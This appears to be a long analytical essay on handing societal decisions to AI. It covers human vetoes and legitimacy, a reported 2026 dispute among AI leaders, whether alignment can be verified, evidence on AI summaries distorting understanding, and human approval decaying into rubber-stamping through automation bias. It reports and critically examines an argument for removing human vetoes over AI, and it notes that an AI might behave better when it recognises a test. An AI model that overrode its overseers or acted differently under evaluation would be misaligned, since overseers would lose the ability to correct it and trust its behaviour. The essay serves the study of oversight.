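A more cautious arrangement would let AI propose decisions but leave people a veto. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a transitional period, but he thinks keeping the veto after that would be like giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI usually decides better, people who overrule it will usually be wrong. He also expects people to veto the recommendations they most need, because moral errors last longest where people least want to correct them. For example, he thinks most people would ignore an AI that advised drastic action for the sake of wild animals.

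Whether a veto helps depends on which decisions people stop and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 950 are right. If people veto 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, they prevent 30 mistakes and lose 95 good decisions. The veto is worth having only if preventing a mistake is worth more than about 3.2 times as much as a good decision (95/30). That probably isn't true for everyday choices, though it easily could be for irreversible ones, because people can usually approve a good plan later but can't undo a catastrophe. Chess is different because a loss counts the same whoever caused it, and the players can start another game.

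### Does a decision need people's endorsement?

The argument about vetoes rests on a disagreement about what makes a decision acceptable. On one view, only the decision's quality matters, so a veto is a safety device that people should remove once it does more harm than good. Others think people are owed a say in the rules they live under, and reasons they can follow, even when someone else knows better. The philosopher David Estlund put this objection to rule by experts as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

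In his 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher applied this objection to machines. He used "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms to gather and process the information behind public decisions and to steer how people act on it. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand, at least broadly, how it was made. As algorithms get better and harder to follow, people can do less of either, so decisions can lose legitimacy even as their results improve. Danaher considered resisting such systems, or accommodating them by having people review them, enhancing human abilities, or pairing people with machines. He doubted that any of these would fully solve the problem.

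Someone who cares only about quality can answer that people already live under rules they don't understand. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, and few borrowers know how a central bank sets interest rates. But some people do understand these things. A taxpayer can hire an accountant to find mistakes, and an opposition party has a reason to publicise flaws. Under a full handoff, perhaps nobody would understand the most important decisions, so nobody could challenge them on other people's behalf.

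### Does endorsement need understanding?

Philosophers have a related debate about moral testimony, which means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. If someone offers Eleanor a leather coat, she may have to ask her friend again. Hills thinks understanding matters because people act well, in the full sense, only when they respond to the reasons that make an action right.

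Paulina Sliwa defended moral testimony in a 2012 paper, arguing that people often take moral advice and that there is usually nothing wrong with it. A woman quarrelling with her brother over an inheritance may know that she can't judge the matter fairly. She may do better to trust an impartial friend than her own reasoning, even if she can't find a mistake in it.

Both philosophers could accept that Eleanor endorses her friend's judgment, since she could have refused the advice and had grounds for trusting her friend. So a person can endorse an adviser without understanding the adviser's reasons, although endorsing the reasons themselves requires understanding them. The surgeon's patient is in the same position, except that other surgeons can check the first one's work.

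In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) apply a similar distinction to AI moral advisers. Their example is a man who tells his friend that it is raining, or points to the window so that she can see for herself. If he tells her, she loses her reason to believe it if he turns out to be untrustworthy, but if he points, she relies on her own eyes. In the same way, people can learn from an AI system's argument even if the system does not understand the subject. Landes and colleagues therefore want AI advisers to ask questions and prompt people to think. They warn that people who only follow advice may gradually lose their moral skills, much as people who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way.

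This is a good reason to prefer advisers that show their reasons. It also matters for handoff, because people who had stopped making moral decisions would find it harder to notice when to take control back. But Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people can see for themselves only what their patience, knowledge and abilities allow. People also have to guard against persuasive but bad arguments, which is part of Dai's worry about corrupted values.

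### A correct conclusion that nobody can follow

Suppose a government has ten days to decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir before the loan that would pay for it expires. Nearly everyone supports the plan. An AI system with an excellent record advises against it on moral grounds, because it has concluded that the reservoir would fill with billions of small animals whose lives contain more suffering than pleasure. The conclusion is correct. But the argument is 10 million words long, the minister can read only about 1.1 million in ten eight-hour days, and nobody has managed to explain the decisive step in a summary.

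On the view that only quality matters, the government should cancel the reservoir, and it would have done better to give the AI system authority over such decisions in advance. If the system can only advise, ministers will probably ignore surprising advice about animals.

However, the ministers don't know that the conclusion is correct, and a good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose only ten in every 1,000 surprising moral claims are true. The AI system accepts nine of those ten, but it also accepts 1% of the 990 false ones, or about ten. So only about half of the surprising claims it accepts are true, even though it rejects 99% of the false ones. The government might still cancel at those odds, since it can look for another loan later but can't easily restore a flooded valley.

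On Danaher's view, parliament would still make the decision and would have to give reasons that citizens can follow. Members can't give the AI system's reasons, but they can say that it has often been right and that waiting is safer than flooding. Whether that is enough depends on whether citizens can reasonably disagree about trusting the system. On Hills's view, a minister who cancels on the AI's advice makes the right choice without fully understanding why it is right, but cancelling at least gives her time to work through the argument. All three views can therefore support the same decision.

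These views give different answers if the AI recommends the irreversible step. Suppose it correctly concludes that the valley must be flooded, and 4,000 residents refuse to leave. If only quality matters, the police should remove them. On Danaher's view, the government would be forcing people from their homes for reasons that no one could explain to them, so it should wait, even though waiting is a mistake. Hills's account adds the practical worry that a minister who doesn't understand the reasons can't tell whether they still apply when circumstances change, for example if the engineers move the dam.

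A defender of handing decisions to AI can fairly ask how many serious mistakes people should accept to keep a say in those decisions. The example makes that question look easier than it is because it assumes the AI is right. Real ministers would have to decide without knowing whether it was, and they could at least reverse a decision to wait.

### The dispute of November 2026

The idea of handoff entered a public dispute between AI companies on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills's sources told her that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely. Mills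 also cited Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills contrasted this with statements by two rivals, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

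Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. He wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said he had mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In his view, it would often be desirable and save many lives, but companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood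 by its report and told Castro that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

Observers disagreed about Amodei's denial. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable at best and found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considered it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

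Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject letting AI run society, so on this question they are closer to one another than to Bentham's Bulldog. Amodei usefully distinguishes governing from completing tasks. Supporters of handing decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, but people can judge a car by counting accidents, without following its reasoning, and they have no similar count for whether a society has the right values.

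But automating many separate tasks can add up to handing government over to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seized power. Voting and consumer choice would matter less. A country could keep its elections while AI drafted the laws, assessed their effects and allocated the money, each as a separate task.

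Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect such a handoff without wanting it. Speaking for himself in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he rejects this "silent consensus", partly because AI has displaced fewer workers so far than those who hold the view would have predicted. He accepts that he could be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. Mowshowitz also opposes handoff, but he thinks the AI companies have no workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

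### Who checks the conditions?

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people had established that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that. The same question applies to the six conditions given by Bentham's Bulldog, because checking them would take human attention.

Some of the checking is feasible. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million decisions, people would need to run about 3 million tests without a failure. At half an hour each, that is 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 750 people. A government could pay for that, and it would take far less attention than reviewing every later decision. But the result means little if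 half an hour isn't enough to judge a decision, if the tests don't resemble the decisions that matter, or if the AI behaves better when it recognises a test.

Philosophical aptitude is harder to check because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, who could tell whether an AI system argues well about problems they understand. Yet he expects the correct moral view to look bizarre, so philosophers might find a brilliant conclusion and a subtle mistake equally strange. Once the AI's aptitude was confirmed, he would ask it whether a value is objectively right or merely one it happens to favour, so trusting its answer depends on having judged its aptitude correctly.

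The conditions also conflict with each other. An AI system that is not allowed to lock in its values will keep changing them, so people who had approved its values would have to check them again later. A system that started out aligned with people's intentions might also conclude that those intentions were wrong. People would then need to understand its reasons to tell whether it had made moral progress or become misaligned.

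Bentham's Bulldog thinks people will probably be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, partly because techniques for understanding AI are improving. He says that in 500 years at the latest, people will either know whether AI is aligned or be dead. But survival is weak evidence of good values, since a system could leave people alive and still waste most of the future. If people had 500 years, speed would no longer be a reason for an early handoff, and on Bostrom's assumptions waiting would lose almost none of the future's value. If people have to decide within months, they need AI's speed more but have much less time to check whether they can trust it.

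His suggestion that people hand over more decisions as their confidence grows partly resolves this. They could start with decisions that are easy to reverse and have measurable results, and keep the irreversible ones for themselves. He also wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions with AI advice. The record from that period would be useful only if those people had enough time and understanding to reject bad advice.

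## How much readers understand when AI shortens the material

A minister can reject bad advice from an AI system only if she understands it, and she will usually have read a short version. AI can shorten the material only so far before she no longer understands it. The faster she can read, the less a summary has to leave out.

### Reading faster

Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on reading speed in *So much to read, so little time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They consider it unlikely that people can double or triple their speed, from about 250 words per minute to 500 or 750, and still understand a text as well as before. Courses and apps have promised much faster reading without loss of understanding ever since Evelyn Wood launched her speed-reading programme in 1959. People who want only the gist can skim and understand a moderate amount.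 To read faster without understanding less, they have to become more skilled in the language by reading a lot and learning more words.

In *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, Schwalm (2025) looked for the speed at which comprehension begins to fall. In many earlier experiments, researchers told people to skim or to read carefully, so each reader decided how much to speed up. Schwalm set the pace herself by displaying a text in grey and moving a black highlight down it one line at a time, so readers could still move their eyes normally. Her results come from 42 students at a Canadian university, all native English speakers, who read twelve life stories, most around 600 words long, and answered six multiple-choice questions about each.

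| Words per minute | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reader's own pace (273 on average) | 56% |
| 225 | 58% |
| 270 | 56% |
| 350 | 58% |
| 360 | 57% |
| 405 | 49% |

Only the fall between 360 and 405 words per minute was statistically significant. It is larger than it looks, because each question had four options and a student who guessed every answer would get about a quarter right. If the students guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers at 360 words per minute and 32% at 405, so reading an eighth faster reduced what they understood by about a quarter.

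Schwalm takes her results as evidence against a strict trade-off between speed and comprehension, but they are compatible with the review by Rayner and colleagues, since 360 words per minute is only about a third faster than the students' own pace. The stories were also easy, at the reading level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old, and the students missed nearly half the questions even at their own pace. With a dense legal text, their comprehension would probably suffer at lower speeds. In a second experiment, people reading English as a foreign language understood significantly less when the speed increased even moderately.

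Her third experiment matters more for people who have to judge what they read. German speakers read short passages in their own language at up to one and a half times their usual pace. Some passages contained a word that didn't fit what came before. At higher speeds readers spent less effort going back over such words, although their general comprehension scores did not fall significantly. An ordinary comprehension test can therefore fail to show that hurried readers check less carefully whether the text makes sense.

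People also don't read much faster when they are short of time. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* describes an experiment in which 39 people read texts under limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. When the limit fell from 90 seconds to 30, their reading speed rose only from 166 to 191 words per minute. They skipped more words and looked back about half as often. The share of multiple-choice questions they answered correctly fell from 83% to 59%. At 191 words per minute a reader covers about 95 words in 30 seconds, so much of the loss may come from text that people never reached.

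Training might raise the limit for a few people. *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* describes trainees of a speed-reading method who understood poorly in one study. In another, a single trained reader read faster than untrained people with close to normal comprehension. Listening doesn't seem to avoid the limit. Schwalm cites a 2021 experiment by Kuperman and colleagues in which 165 adults understood sped-up recordings as well as slower ones, but only up to 315 words per minute.

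At 360 words per minute, a 40-hour week of reading covers 864,000 words instead of 571,000. The compression ratio for 10 million words of deliberation falls from 17.5 to about 11.6. That is a useful gain for a fluent reader with an easy text, but even that reader would leave more than nine tenths of the material unread.

### What readers learn from AI summaries

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) tested 195 college-age people on passages based on the American College Test, a university entrance exam, in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*. In a randomized cross-over design, which compares each person's results under different conditions, participants tried four GPT-based tools: summaries, outlines, a chatbot that answered questions and a chatbot that held a Socratic discussion. Skilled readers understood the passages less accurately from the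 summaries than from the originals, according to *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how AI affects its users. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details the readers needed.

It makes sense that skilled readers would lose the most from summaries. Suppose a passage makes 20 important points, and a summary keeps 12 of them in plain language. A skilled reader who would pick up 18 points from the original loses at least six by reading the summary instead. A weaker reader who would pick up only eight from the original could gain up to four. The people who decide on difficult policy questions, and the experts who advise them, are more often skilled readers.

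Evidence on simplified texts is mixed. Al-Refai and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's simplifications improved students' comprehension. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan is more doubtful. He writes in *AI and Reading Comprehension* (Shanahan on Literacy) that AI can easily lower a text's estimated reading level by breaking up sentences and replacing hard words, but that the few existing studies don't establish whether people then understand it better.

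The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which readers could ask questions. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) recruited Americans without medical training to read about health research. Each of the 50 people who finished the study read three plain-language summaries written by experts. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalised summary based on the conversation. They scored 9.83 on average with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the experts' (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39), an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Most of the 13 lost only a point, but some of the larger losses followed conversations that drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

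The experiment can't show that the AI's writing caused the difference. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped, although Chan and colleagues found no sign of gradual learning. People had also spent time thinking of questions before they read the personalised version, and that thinking might have helped them whoever wrote the text. Of the 83 people who began the reading tasks, 33 dropped out.

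Another reason this result looks better than Etkin's is that the tests used different kinds of questions. The exam passages came with questions about the original text, so readers could lose marks because of something the summary left out. Chan and colleagues chose questions that people could answer from a plain-language summary alone, so their test measured how well people understood the main message but could not detect the loss of details missing from that summary. Both results can be right, because AI can explain a short version well even when that version omits things a careful reader of the original would have found.

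### Feeling informed and being informed

Chan and colleagues also asked people to rate each summary on nine qualities, including how simple, informative and faithful to the research it seemed. The personalised summaries got higher ratings on all nine. But the ratings were almost unrelated to how well people answered the comprehension questions (no correlation was larger than 0.08). A sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a weak relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

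In a 2025 experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, Guo and colleagues found the same gap between impressions and results. Readers rated summaries by language models and by people about equally but understood the human ones better. A legislature that wanted to know whether its members understood their AI briefings would therefore have to ask them about the contents, not just whether they liked the briefings.

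Using AI may also make people less willing to read for themselves afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, another American entrance exam. After a short pretest, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with five questions, while the other worked alone. Both groups then answered three more questions without the assistant. Among the 168 people in the analysis, the assistant group answered 76% of these correctly and the other group 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The assistant group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the other group.

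How people used the assistant seems to matter. In a larger experiment with fractions, 61% of the people who had the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked on their own, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant (77%). People chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a pretest.

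Liu and colleagues studied help with questions, not summaries, and tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes. Participants lost no pay for skipping questions, so a minister with a career at stake might try harder. Still, summaries are supposed to leave people free to open the original when something seems wrong, and that freedom is less useful to readers who have lost the habit of working through a hard text.

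### What the summaries leave out

If a thousand people send their views to a parliament, a summary will favour some of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a large test of whose views AI summaries represent. For each of ten questions, the researchers asked a different group of 300 Americans to write an opinion. They then had 18 language models summarize the 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them, and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that could score every summary against every opinion. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but much better than those of large general-purpose models.

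Unusual opinions scored lower for representation with every model. The researchers used software to pick out the opinions whose content differed most from the rest. Across the ten questions, these scored an average of 0.036 lower than other opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001. The scale stretches people's five-point ratings over a range of eight points, so 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 of a rating point. This average loss is small, but a few unusual opinions could still have disappeared completely.

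The researchers also asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes were less well represented too, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs. This group had an overlap of less than 10% with the people the software had picked out. Many had fairly common views but expressed them with uncertainty. By contrast, one person made the very rare argument that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but didn't consider it a minority view.

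Some of this loss is reasonable, because a short summary that gave one person's argument as much space as one made by a hundred would misrepresent the group. But a reader deciding what to do needs the best reasons as well as the most common ones, and a rare point can be decisive, like the sentence about the factory's title deeds. A model that looks for common themes will tend to drop such a point because only one person made it.

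The study's detailed analysis of two models, with up to 1,000 comments, found that no position in the order gave a comment a consistent advantage, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings. The models' scores improved as they were given more comments, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

In long debates, however, the order can matter a great deal. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. They first showed that a standard similarity measure can score inaccurate summaries above an accurate one. In a made-up debate about office spending, it gave 0.71 to a summary that left out one of the three speakers and 0.72 to one that swapped two speakers' opinions, but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. They therefore had another model work out from each summary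 what each person had said, and compared the result with that person's actual speech.

In summaries by four of the five models, how well a speaker was represented clearly depended on when they spoke. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 had only a slight preference for early speakers. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention made no significant difference to this bias. The bias fell in every model when each speech was summarized separately and the results were sorted into issues, positions, arguments and proposals before being combined.

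The Claude models still represented people less faithfully if they spoke a language other than English, even when the models worked from the parliament's official translations, which may already have lost some of the meaning. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, but only after the step-by-step method had reduced the number of speakers it left out. The models' errors with right-wing members were mostly omissions rather than claims the members hadn't made.

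Language models also drop the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this in summaries of scientific research and called it generalization bias. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over the age of 60. Shortening this to "the drug lowers blood pressure" extends the claim to women and younger people, whom the trial didn't test. Similarly, in a policy debate, "the plan would cut flooding if the upstream towns also build reservoirs" can become "the plan would cut flooding". The study predates current models, which may do this less often.

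### Why omissions are harder to notice than errors

Researchers use two measures to separate errors from omissions:

precision = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

recall = points from the source that the summary includes / all points in the source

Suppose residents raise 40 objections to a new road and a summary correctly reports ten of them. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. A reader can check the precision by looking up ten passages, but to check the recall she has to find the other 30 objections by going through the material the summary was meant to save her from reading.

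Cunningham and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this when a summary didn't mention a speaker at all. They gave it a perfect score for precision, because it contained no false statement about him, and zero for recall. A reader who checked every sentence against the transcript would find nothing wrong.

Readers also have more chances to notice an error than an omission. A false claim may conflict with something the reader already knows, with another sentence in the summary or with what a colleague has read. Readers notice an omission only if they already expect the missing point. An engineer who reads a summary about a dam will notice that it doesn't mention earthquakes, but a farmer probably won't. This may be one reason why people's ratings of a summary reveal so little, since they can only rate what it includes.

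Omissions are probably also more common than false statements. Chan and colleagues measured both in summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote without any information about the reader. On average, the original research supported about 98% of the simplified claims, but the summaries covered only 43% of the questions that participants had asked about the research. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the questions may have had no answer in the material, but they suggest that omissions are the larger problem.

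### How summaries shift opinions

What a summary includes can also change people's minds. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health topics. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summaries moved people's attitudes toward whatever they stressed, by 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. After reading about the benefits, the average person was more favourable than about 60% of the control group.

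The summaries had a weaker effect on people's intentions and on which policies they supported. Only summaries about harms had a clear effect on these, of 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI.

People ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant, but opposite summaries of the same topic left readers' attitudes about half a standard deviation apart, so the summaries can't both have brought readers to the view that the full evidence supports. Every sentence in both summaries could have been accurate, so even perfect precision would not have protected readers. The experiment measured attitudes only once, after a single page, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether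 repeated summaries would produce a larger one.

People may not realise how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products from Amazon's descriptions. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries to give each product a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The estimates imply that a summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones.

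When a summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews, and they consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful. Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate the influence of the summaries. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since people can find a text unhelpful and still know that it affected them. Political loyalties might also make people harder to persuade than they were in this study, where participants chose a dog leash for a friend.

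Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues on social media arguments. People who read AI summaries of polarized discussions wrongly thought that opinion was balanced. When the page showed what percentage of commenters agreed, people conformed more to the majority. In a public consultation, a summary can therefore hide a deep division, and adding percentages to correct this can put pressure on people in the minority.

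### Which losses better models could remove

The experiments with Etkin's summaries, the 3,000 opinions and the European debates all used models that newer ones have since replaced, so some of the losses they found are probably already smaller. GPT-5 handled the middle of a debate much better than the smaller models did. In tests by Chan and colleagues, the share of simplified claims without support in the source fell from about 5% with GPT-4o to about 2% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also checked the claims, so it may have undercounted its own errors, but researchers had compared its judgments on this measure with those of medical experts.

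The loss of unusual opinions looks harder to fix. The gap in representation was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, which ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-5. The strongest models should have had a clearly smaller gap if ability alone solved the problem, so developers may have to change the method instead, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they had models summarize each speech separately. Letting people criticize a draft might also help, as it did for minorities in the Habermas Machine experiments.

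Any AI system that shortens material by a factor of 1,750 has to leave out nearly all of it, and it can choose well only if it has information about what matters to the reader. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of each participant, its summaries covered 56% of the participants' questions instead of 43%. But the summaries also included more background explanations that the researchers couldn't verify. The share of explanations that matched a small set of excerpts from the medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. An explanation can be true without appearing in those excerpts, so the 49% that didn't match weren't necessarily false. Still, the results suggest that tailoring summaries to a reader may also lead a model further beyond its sources.

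The remaining losses come from the reader's own limits. A better model won't let a person follow an argument faster or judge more accurately how much she has understood, and fluent, well-organised prose might even make her overconfident. She could judge her understanding better from a short quiz than from her own impression, provided that someone wrote the questions from the full material. Questions based on the summary would only test her understanding of the summary.

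Readers can partly protect themselves from a summary's influence by looking at some of the original first. In the product experiment, a summary had less than half as much effect on people who had already read four reviews. A minister with an hour for a proposal could use the first ten minutes to read randomly chosen passages from the full material, about 2,400 words at an ordinary reading speed. She would have less time for the summary, and such a small sample would probably miss any single decisive point, but she would have some view of her own before reading what an AI system had chosen for her.

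## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

After reading the summary and her sample of the original, the minister has to sign the proposal or send it back. Everyone who hasn't read the material relies on her signature, but it protects them only if she would have refused a bad proposal. An approval is a rubber stamp if the person would have given it whether or not the proposal was sound. People rubber-stamp proposals out of haste, boredom or trust. Even someone who reads every word can do it, if any well-written argument would persuade her.

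### What other people can learn from an approval

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 proposals and 900 of them are sound. A hurried reviewer approves 99% of the sound ones (891) and 95% of the unsound ones (95). A proposal she approves has a 90.4% chance of being sound (891/986), barely more than the 90% chance it had before she reviewed it. A careful reviewer approves 97% of the sound proposals (873) and 20% of the unsound ones (20), so a proposal she approves has a 97.8% chance of being sound. The careful reviewer rejects 27 sound proposals, compared with nine for the hurried reviewer, but she also rejects 80 unsound ones instead of five.

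In general:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of sound proposals approved / share of unsound proposals approved)

The ratio in brackets is exactly 1 for a perfect rubber stamp, about 1.04 for the hurried reviewer, and about 4.85 for the careful one. Most real reviewers fall between these extremes, so rubber-stamping is a matter of degree.

Critics often point to a high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping, but on its own it proves nothing.

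| Reviewer | Sound before review | Approval rate | Sound after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 90% | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| Careful | 90% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| Careful, with better proposals | 99% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 90% |

To judge whether a reviewer is careful, we need to know what she does with unsound proposals, because her approval rate alone can mislead. A careful reviewer may approve 96% of proposals because nearly all of them are good, and they may be good because people submit better work when they expect a careful reader. A reviewer who rejects proposals at random can have a low approval rate while adding no information.

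### More proposals than reviewers can read

If a sound review takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 in an eight-hour day. When 320 proposals arrive, she can skim each for 90 seconds, long enough to read about 360 words, or review 32 properly and approve the other 288 without review.

Suppose she does the latter and is otherwise the careful reviewer from the table. With 32 proposals a day, about 3.2 are unsound, and she catches 2.6 and misses 0.6. With 320 proposals, 32 are unsound. She still catches 2.6, but now misses more than 29. The volume has grown tenfold and the missed errors about 46-fold, yet her manager sees her catching as many as ever. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that institutions learn only from the errors they detect, so their records can look reassuring while undetected errors pile up.

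The value of her approval also depends on how she records her work. If she notes which 32 proposals she reviewed, each one she approved among them still has a 97.8% chance of being sound. If she signs all 320 in the same way, nobody can tell which ones she reviewed, and each approved proposal has only a 90.7% chance of being sound.

Hiring more reviewers delays overload for less time than one might expect. If the load grows by a share g each year and capacity otherwise stays the same, multiplying the number of reviewers by κ delays overload by ln κ / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that doubling the reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, so the paper favours limits on incoming work.

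The 30% is an illustration, and no load grows at a compound rate forever. If AI tools also made reviewers faster every year, reviewers would be overloaded only if the load grew faster than their speed. But submissions can jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

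### Doctors with an AI system that gets worse

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to rubber-stamp decisions even when they have as much time as they want.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they wanted, and an AI system recommended an answer every time. Before they started, they read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers made it right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording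 than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, a method that should keep people from anchoring on it. These unassisted answers did not get significantly worse, so the later recordings were probably no harder, and the AI's advice lowered accuracy.

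In the last block, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of their final answers right, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw it at the start. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, because confidence in their own first answers fell even though those answers were as good as before. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, but 18 said they had noticed it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

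The physicians were still not simply rubber-stamping the AI's advice. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that they rejected 58% of the bad advice and accepted 42%. The experiment also covered only one task, without a patient to examine, and an AI system that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that fails occasionally. On the other hand, the physicians did not face the time pressure of a full waiting room.

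*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that tested whether experience protects people from bad AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but even they misrated most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

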